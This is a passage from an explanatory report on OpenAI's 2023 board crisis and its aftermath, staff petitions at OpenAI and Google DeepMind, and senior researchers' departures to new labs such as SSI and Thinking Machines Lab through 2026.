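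The directors had just dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, but he still had some influence over who would replace them. GeekWire reported on a text thread from that November in which he discussed candidates for the new board with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Scott's response to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, was a "strong, strong no". The outgoing directors also had to accept the final list, so the thread does not prove that Altman and Microsoft chose the board.

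Altman wrote in his message that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. That was true of that week, but Murati and Sutskever both left in 2024. Taylor (2023) wrote that he intended to "step away" once the transitional work was done, but he was still chairman when he testified in May 2026.

### The directors' reasons

Toner gave the first detailed account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2023 she had published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

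Official filings show that Altman was the fund's legal owner until 2024, but the claim that he had kept this from the board rests on Toner's word. Her claim that the board had no notice of ChatGPT's launch has some corroboration. Zilis, who was still a director at the launch in November 2022, testified that the "entire board" had been extremely concerned about the lack of notice, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She is not a neutral witness, since she is close to Musk and his lawyers called her to testify. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and did not expect a hit, so the failure to tell the board looks more like carelessness than concealment. Toner testified that the lack of notice had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She saw it as evidence that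 Altman was not trying to help the directors oversee him.

Sutskever's deposition partly supports Toner's account of the effort to remove her. He confirmed that he and Altman had discussed whether the board should ask her to leave, and that he had at one point been in favour. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper like hers. He did not say that Altman had lied about it.

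Sutskever's memo is the most important document behind the dismissal. He wrote it because the three independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that he thought the board should dismiss Altman. Fearing a leak, he sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a form designed to disappear. If Altman had found out about the discussions, Sutskever said, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman, which was not yet public at the time of his deposition.

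According to a passage in the memo about the dispute before Anthropic's founding, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither agreed nor refused. Sutskever testified that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions, but thought they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This complaint was more about indecision than lying. It also suggests that the 2020 split involved a dispute over who would run research, which neither company mentioned publicly at the time.

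The memo shows what the directors were given, but much of it was hearsay. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has since denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever also wrote that Brockman's previous employer, the payments company Stripe, had essentially fired him. That claim came from Murati too, and Sutskever did not ask Brockman about it. In several places he suggested people the directors could talk to, but he did not know whether they had done so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

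Scott proposed a less flattering explanation in an email to colleagues on 19 November 2023, writing that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" over various issues. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) published the email's opening. Scott was writing from outside OpenAI, and his own company was trying to get Altman back. But Sutskever did have a personal grievance. His memo accused Altman of setting Pachocki against him, and he testified that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. The same events could have given him both a personal grievance and a justified complaint about dishonesty.

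### What the 2026 trial changed

The trial showed how much the directors had relied on Murati. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about Altman's management, apparently for Altman to read. She wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc" caused chaos, and she asked him to raise his concerns with her directly so that she didn't hear them from others. She wrote the list more than a year before the dismissal, so she did not invent her criticisms afterwards to justify it.

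Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified first-hand about something Sutskever had known only second-hand. Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had said a new model did not need to go before the company's safety board. She answered "No" when asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

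This is probably the strongest example against Altman, because it is specific and the person he spoke to described it under oath. Murati also called the discrepancy a "misalignment" between the two men, a milder word than lying. She said her concerns had been "completely management related", and that she had wanted Altman back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust. She could think Altman had misled her and still think his sudden removal was worse. According to Robertson and colleagues, she added that the problems continued after his return.

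Toner was more critical of Murati in her testimony. She said that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially strengthened the board's own, but that after the dismissal Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow ..."

Toner repeated that no single act had led to the dismissal and described a pattern that included problems with honesty, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's processes. A former director also told jurors of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Sutskever confirmed the accusations in his memo and said such behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, The Star reported. His shares in OpenAI were then worth about $7 billion, so he had little to gain financially from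 damaging the company's chief executive.

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he called himself an honest and trustworthy businessman, said there had been "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors handled his removal. He also said he had not known about some of the accusations, which is plausible because Sutskever deliberately kept the memo from him. In March 2024 Altman had apologised for one episode, saying he should have shown "more grace and care" with a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI. He did not name Toner or admit to lying about her.

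The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe. No court has ruled on whether Altman misled his board.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee the promised review, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers examined Altman's dismissal, his and Brockman's removal from the board, and management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board or that the lawyers found themselves. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, saying that WilmerHale had conducted "dozens of interviews" and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

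According to the summary that OpenAI released, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. WilmerHale also found that the board's announcement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. It concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

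Both sides could claim some support from the summary. If the announcement accurately gave the directors' reasons, they believed that Altman had not been candid with them, but the summary does not settle whether they were right. Saying that his conduct did not mandate removal is also weaker than saying that it did not justify removal, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal. The finding about product safety does not necessarily contradict Toner, who had complained that Altman gave the board wrong information about safety processes. That is a complaint about honesty, even if the products were safe.

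After receiving the findings, the board said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman. It gave Altman back his board seat and added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also promised changes including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

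OpenAI never published the report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted when the review ended, so outsiders cannot see which accusations WilmerHale tested or how it assessed the screenshots. At the trial Zilis called the lack of a published report "more concerning than anything else" about the aftermath, because in her view the firm had not told the public what really happened. Companies often keep such reports private to protect witnesses and legal privilege. But Taylor and Summers owed their board seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should go would have undone it. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Even a redacted report would have let others judge that for themselves.

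### A lawful decision without a plan

WilmerHale found that the board had the power to dismiss Altman, and nobody has shown otherwise. The directors made their mistakes before and after they dismissed him.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". The directors had a reason for secrecy, because Altman knew the company far better than they did and needed to win over only one of the four. But they could have had an outside lawyer check the memo's second-hand claims against documents, and agreed in advance what to tell Microsoft and the staff in the first hour, without alerting him.

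The directors also never gave a usable explanation. Their accusation that Altman was "not consistently candid" was serious enough to make people suspect a crime, but too vague to assess. They may have feared a defamation suit, and giving examples could have exposed Murati as a source. But they had 52 pages of material and did not find a way to share even one incident from it with the staff. Lightcap, who had not taken part in the decision, ended up explaining it to employees.

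The planning for a successor was worse. The directors announced that Murati was "exceptionally qualified" and that they expected a "seamless transition", but had not made sure she would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and that Murati did not realize she had "a pivotal role to play" in doing so. The directors should have settled this with her before Friday. If she had refused, they would have known they had no successor inside the company and could have waited until they found one.

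Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman. He then avoided the internet for most of the weekend, The Star reported, and did not at first know that Microsoft planned to hire the employees.

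## When a staff petition moves a board: the OpenAI letter and other cases

OpenAI's directors could lawfully have ignored the employees who threatened to resign in November 2023, and for a day they did. The Irish Times reported that employees and investors had not yet persuaded the directors to resign and reinstate Altman, but the directors gave way that Tuesday. Google's managers gave way to a staff petition against military work in 2018, although the petition carried very little threat. They have rejected similar demands from AI staff since then.

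### What makes a threat to leave believable

Signing a letter is easy, so a board has to guess how many signatories would actually leave. That depends largely on whether they have somewhere to go together. Companies that poach staff usually want only a few of the best people, which leaves everyone else with good reason to stay.

Microsoft removed that problem for OpenAI's staff. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, included "colleagues" in the team he offered Altman and Brockman, and promised the group the resources it needed. On the day of the dismissal he had also pointed out that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under its long-term agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's staff could therefore expect Microsoft to have much of the technology and computing power they were used to. Salesforce offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers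 who resigned, according to Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, but this was less useful to the signatories who were not researchers.

A staff petition puts more pressure on a board when a larger share of staff sign it and when the signers are hard to replace. A short deadline adds to that pressure because the board has no time to recruit replacements or persuade signers one by one.

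Public signatures make it embarrassing to back down, and they let undecided colleagues see how many others have signed. At OpenAI, the public could see employees' enthusiasm more easily than the names on the letter. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Large numbers of employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media, The Guardian reported.

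A board can weaken a staff petition if it has a successor the staff respect, since that person can give them a reason to stay. OpenAI's directors had lost Murati's support by Monday, and Shear was a stranger to most of the company.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer at a lab has 100 colleagues and holds $2 million in unvested shares. Each colleague who leaves reduces the value of those shares by 1%. A rival offers $1.2 million in its own shares to anyone who joins it, but the engineer would forfeit the unvested shares by accepting.

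Resigning alone would cost the engineer $800,000. If 40 colleagues had already left, staying would be worth $1.2 million, the same as leaving. If 90 had left, staying would be worth only $200,000, and even an engineer who disliked the dismissed chief executive would be better off leaving.

Signing a petition differs from resigning because someone who signs can still change their mind. Suppose an engineer who signs and then stays after the petition fails loses $100,000 in bonuses, and one who doesn't sign loses the same amount if the chief executive returns and bears a grudge. If the board gives in, nobody leaves and the shares keep their full value. If it refuses, all the other signatories resign, and the engineer then stays or leaves, whichever pays more.

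| Other signatories | Chance that the board gives in | Resign now | Wait without signing | Sign and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | $1.20m | $1.80m | $1.70m |
| 30 | 10% | $1.20m | $1.45m | $1.37m |
| 50 | 30% | $1.20m | $1.41m | $1.44m |
| 90 | 90% | $1.20m | $1.83m | $1.92m |

With 50 other signatories, for instance, signing gives the engineer a 30% chance of $2 million and a 70% chance of $1.2 million, an average of $1.44 million. Resigning at once is the worst choice in every row. Signing never costs the engineer more than $100,000 on average, and it starts to pay somewhere between 30 and 50 signatories. Each new signature makes signing more attractive to everyone who has not signed, so a petition that passes that point can spread through a company within hours.

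In the table, the engineer can expect less with 50 signatories than with 10 or 90, because a petition of that size is large enough to wreck the company but still likely to fail. Once 50 staff have signed, they therefore have a strong interest in recruiting the rest.

The board can't dismiss the threat just because signing was easy. Once 90 people have signed, each expects the others to leave and would then be better off leaving too. This depends on the rival's offer. If the engineer could find only $100,000 elsewhere, staying with shares worth $200,000 would still be the better choice, and the board could dismiss the threat.

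Someone still has to sign while it is risky. At OpenAI, Murati signed first and several other senior people also signed, so a junior engineer deciding on Monday morning had less reason to fear being singled out.

### Why OpenAI's staff signed

OpenAI's employees had a good deal of money at stake when the board dismissed Altman. They were about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, with the investment firm Thrive Capital as the lead buyer. The offer was due to end in early December and nobody had yet wired the money, according to Fortune (2023), which called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, by Clark, Holmes and Victor, reports that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price.

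Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Shared equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each, though former employees and investors could sell too. The sale resumed as soon as Altman returned. It closed in February 2024 at the same valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

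So the staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had much less reason to carry out their threat, since a mass move to Microsoft would also have ended the share sale. The sale doesn't explain why people with few or no shares to sell would sign, and with 97% of the company on the list, there must have been some. The best test would be a breakdown of signatures by how much each person stood to sell, but nobody has published one.

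The best evidence of loyalty to Altman and Brockman comes from before the letter. Pachocki and another senior researcher, Szymon Sidor, quit before Nadella announced a new team at Microsoft and before there was a petition to sign. SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, described both as leaders of the work on GPT-4 and GPT-5. On Saturday night most employees publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman. They also took a risk, because the board was still in charge. But a person could want Altman back without admiring him, as Murati did.

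Some employees probably signed because everyone around them was signing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that worked on controlling future AI systems, refused and later described pressure to sign. According to *OpenAI #8*, thezvi's summary of a 2024 interview with Aschenbrenner, he thought the directors should resign but objected that the letter included no request for an independent board to replace them. The objection is slightly odd, because the signatories did ask for two new lead independent directors, though not for a wholly independent board.

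OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for leaking information. By his account, the company had first questioned him about his team's loyalty and about what he did during the board crisis. He also said OpenAI told him it would have given him only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about poor security. His refusal to sign the letter was therefore at most part of the reason. thezvi concluded more broadly that if refusing was dangerous, the 97% figure is weak evidence of how many people believed what they signed. That reasoning is sound, but one man's account can't establish how many of his colleagues were afraid.

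Toner also attributed the revolt partly to fear. In her May 2024 podcast interview, she said many employees were scared to oppose Altman after seeing him retaliate against others, according to techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*. She added that staff had seen only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the destruction of the company, and had naturally preferred the first. Toner had an obvious interest in explanations that did not reflect badly on the board, but her point about the two outcomes is hard to dispute, and it holds even if nobody was afraid. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, made a similar point in a post that The Guardian quoted, writing that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

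The signatories appealed to OpenAI's mission. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* quoted their accusation that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Some signatories surely meant it. Yet they were threatening to move to Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders, when OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to stop shareholders' interests from coming first. Someone who cared most about the mission would at least have wanted to know whether the directors had discovered something alarming.

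The directors had not explained their decision to remove Altman, even inside the company. The signatories complained about this at length, so it is the best documented of their grievances. The board's silence also strengthened their other motives. Loyalty, a share sale and the opinion of colleagues all favored signing, and employees had heard no specific and serious accusation against Altman to weigh against them. The silence alone would probably have angered many employees, but it is hard to believe that 747 would have signed in a day without the money and the pressure to join in.

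### Project Maven, 2018

Google's staff won their best-known victory with a much weaker threat. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon build AI to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018).

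More than 3,000 people had signed by April, and nearly 4,000 by mid-May. By then about a dozen employees had resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One of them said they were "less and less impressed" by how the company was treating people's concerns. Alphabet then employed roughly 85,000 people, according to HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department*, so just under 5% of the workforce had signed and about one employee in 7,000 had resigned.

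On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew the contract. A celebratory email to more than 4,000 signatories said that Google would not pursue similar Pentagon contracts either, according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). The staff had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but Google would let it expire instead. Google also published AI principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. This fell short of the ban on warfare technology that the staff had wanted, because Google could still sell other services to armed forces.

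Google was under much less pressure than OpenAI's board would face five years later. No rival had offered to hire the signatories, and Google could easily have replaced a dozen people. But a petition with little threat behind it can succeed when it asks for a small concession, and these signatories were asking for much less than OpenAI's staff would. Google could satisfy them by giving up one contract, without removing anyone from office, and refusing would have prolonged an embarrassing public argument.

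### The DeepMind letter, 2024

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter dated 16 May 2024, and they had an older promise to rely on. When Google bought the lab in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a commitment that nobody would use the lab's technology for military or surveillance purposes. The leaders later lost much of their independence. A bid for more autonomy failed in 2021, and Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team in 2023. DeepMind's leaders had hoped an ethics board would govern the technology, but it met only once. TIME reported both the letter and this history.

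The signatories were worried because Google Cloud was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to governments and armed forces, among them Israel's defence ministry. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using the technology, to cut off military users, and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. They wrote that they believed the leaders shared their concerns.

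At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. She said Google Cloud's terms of service bound its customers. Three months after the letter, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that Google had met none of the demands. TIME mentioned no resignations over the dispute.

About 5% of DeepMind's staff supported the letter, almost the same share as had supported the Maven petition at Google, so the level of support can't explain the different outcomes. One likely reason is that the DeepMind staff were petitioning people who lacked the power to agree. One employee had told TIME that April, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more." The contracts belonged to Google Cloud, whose managers could treat the letter as another division's problem. The signatories were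 also asking Google to give up more than one contract, since it would have had to stop selling some of its best technology to a whole class of customers.

### The refusal of 2026

In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its published principles. The next year it negotiated with the Pentagon over the use of Gemini, its main AI model, for classified work. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse the work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes.

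Google signed the contract that same day, according to The Decoder. The contract let the Pentagon use the models for "any lawful government purpose" and committed Google to adjusting their safety filters at the government's request. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. One DeepMind researcher interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said about 1,000 people had signed the petition by early May. That would be little more than 1% even of Google's 2018 workforce, which was much smaller.

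A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had learned from it and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The former employee added that layoffs across the industry had weakened everyone's position. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract or the letter. These explanations are plausible but probably incomplete, because organisers could evidently still reach as many people as in 2018 when the subject was their own jobs. In July 2026 union leaders gave Pichai a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

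Giving in had also become riskier. Anthropic had refused similar terms, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the armed forces and defence contractors to stop using its products. Google's managers could reasonably fear the same. They could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted such terms. This left employees who objected on principle with few places to go. Anthropic was the obvious choice among the frontier labs, but the signatories had no equivalent of Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff.

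Those who did leave left one at a time. A Google director resigned in June over the military contracts, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to stop the deal. In July, he described in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he had lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch and then messaged the chief executive directly. He also wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in.

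Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the contract, but did not resign until October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Google may have lost able people and some of its reputation through these departures, but they were spread over several months, so it never faced losing a whole team at once.

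DeepMind's London staff have since sought bargaining power that does not depend on leaving. In a vote of DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union, 98% backed a bid for union recognition, according to Fortune (2026). Google rejected the request but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*).

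By 1 December, a formal ballot was approaching to decide whether the union could negotiate for 1,200 employees. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), two organisers said they wanted a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that lets armed forces automate killing. Winning the ballot may not secure that right, because when British law compels an employer to recognise a union, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to add other subjects.

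## Leading researchers leave for new companies and rivals, 2024 to 2026

Most researchers who leave an AI company resign without making demands, usually send colleagues a friendly message, and join or start a competitor a few months later. OpenAI lost its chief scientist and its chief technology officer this way in 2024. By the end of March 2026, all 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI had reportedly left, and the companies that OpenAI's former leaders had started were also losing founders.

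### The OpenAI resignations of 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI on 14 May 2024, six months after he had voted to dismiss Altman. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under its current leaders, which is hard to take at face value because he had written a memo accusing Altman of lying. He also wrote that his next project meant a lot to him personally. Pachocki, who had quit when the board dismissed Altman, became chief scientist.

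Jan Leike resigned at the same time and was much blunter. He and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

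Unlike most parting complaints, Leike's included a claim that outsiders could check. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given his team the promised fifth of its computing power. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to do similar work.

Murati resigned on 25 September 2024, writing that she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration". Two other research leaders resigned the same day. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, wrote that he needed a break. Barret Zoph ran post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He called his resignation a personal career decision. Altman told staff that the three had decided independently and amicably. Murati and Zoph founded a company together within five months, so their plans may not have been entirely separate.

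OpenAI did not visibly falter after these departures. A week after Murati resigned, it closed a $6.6 billion funding round at a valuation of $157 billion. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 reached the public in July 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). But investors had negotiated most of the round before they heard about Murati, and OpenAI was hiring quickly and buying far more computing power each year. Nobody can know what models it would have built if Sutskever and Murati had stayed. OpenAI later hired Zoph back, a small sign that it missed some of the people who left.

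### Exit agreements and vested equity

People who left OpenAI before the summer of 2024 had a strong reason not to criticise it. On 17 May, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested, a penalty that AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) described as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

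OpenAI's staff held "units", rights to a share of future profits, rather than ordinary shares. This threat would not work with ordinary vested shares, but the company that managed the units had given itself very broad powers over them. A separation letter told people they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. OpenAI could also do someone a lot of harm by excluding them from the next tender offer.

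Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected to lose units that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied to Vox's report the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". The following Wednesday, Vox published documents that raised questions about his account. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Lightcap the agreement not to criticise OpenAI.

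The documents show that OpenAI's senior managers had approved the policy and that it was not a junior lawyer's mistake. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* also took them as a sign that Altman knew about it, which goes a little too far. Chief executives sign many legal papers without studying every clause, and Altman's signature was on the incorporation papers, not on the letters that departing employees received.

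OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It removed the promise not to criticise from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from that promise.

The agreements help explain why so few people gave candid reasons for leaving OpenAI before May 2024. They can't explain why Murati, McGrew and Zoph gave only personal reasons that September, when they could have criticised the company without risking their units. Senior people have other reasons to be tactful. They usually own equity that they hope will rise in value, and anyone planning a start-up will want to recruit former colleagues without starting a feud.

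### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever announced his new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), on 19 June 2024, five weeks after leaving OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. They intended to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and to do so safely before selling anything. Fortune (2024) reported that they described SSI as "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map."

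Investors therefore had no product or revenue on which to base a price. They paid $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). By April 2025 SSI had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with $500 million of it from the venture firm Greenoaks (OODA Loop). SSI had released nothing between the two rounds, and the sixfold rise mostly reflected what investors thought Sutskever might achieve and their eagerness to own a share of it while AI valuations were rising generally.

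Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. After SSI refused, Meta hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, according to Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors*. Gross left on 29 June. Sutskever took over as chief executive, made Levy president and wrote that Gross's time at SSI had been "winding down". He added that SSI was "flattered" by would-be buyers' interest but wanted to see its work through, The American Bazaar reported.

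SSI lost one of its three founders after a year. The departure is weak evidence of how much a start-up depends on its founders, because the technical team already reported to Sutskever and investors had backed the company because of him.

In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took a stake in SSI that SSI called "substantial". SSI said its research was now "worth scaling", and that the investment would let it do so by increasing its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, still gave SSI's valuation as $32 billion and noted that the company had no product or revenue yet.

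Neither company disclosed the size of the investment. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since the two earlier rounds had already raised $3 billion. Globes also expected SSI to spend much of Nvidia's money on Nvidia processors. If so, the investment is weaker evidence of confidence in SSI's research than the same sum would be from an investor with nothing to sell to SSI.

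By August 2026 SSI had a little over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and its $32 billion valuation came to roughly $600 million per employee. Gavin Baker, one of its investors, said then that its first language model would appear within days. By early December, two and a half years after Sutskever left OpenAI, there was no sign of a public release, so outsiders had no published model by which to judge his work since. Globes reported speculation from outside experts and an anonymous tester that SSI's model could keep learning after its training ended, which ordinary language models can't do.

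### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, has been more open about its work and has lost more of its founders. She started it in February 2025 with Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, according to Contrary Research. Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, had left it for Anthropic in August 2024 and stayed about six months. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* described an initial team of 30 that included recruits from Meta and the French lab Mistral.

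Within five months the lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It had no product until that October, when it launched Tinker, a service for adapting existing models. The lab is a public benefit corporation like OpenAI and Anthropic, but Murati reportedly arranged for her board vote to outweigh all the other directors' votes combined. That would prevent the other directors from dismissing her the way four OpenAI directors had dismissed Sam Altman while she worked there.

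Keegan reported in *Two cofounders leave Thinking Machines Lab to return to OpenAI* that Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. That summer, Meta had reportedly offered him as much as $1.5 billion over several years, a figure the company disputed.

On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that the lab had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer. Soon afterwards Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another early member of the lab's team, were returning to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph would work directly for Simo. Simo wrote that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. The lab had lost three of its six founders in about three months. Soumith Chintala, who had helped create PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, replaced Zoph.

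The departures did not stop the lab from getting chips or training a model. On 10 March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had invested in it and that the lab would start installing at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems in early 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

In July the lab released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch, and let anyone download the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gave the model's size as 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lab conceded Inkling was not the best model available and aimed it at firms that wanted to customise it.

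Thinking Machines Lab had much less time and computing power than OpenAI or Google, so Inkling would probably have been behind their models even if Zoph and Metz had not left in January. Its second-rank performance therefore doesn't show whether the departures hurt the lab.

Funding is also a poor measure. By September, Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). In November it was seeking $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, more than three times its 2025 valuation. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко) also reported that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta.

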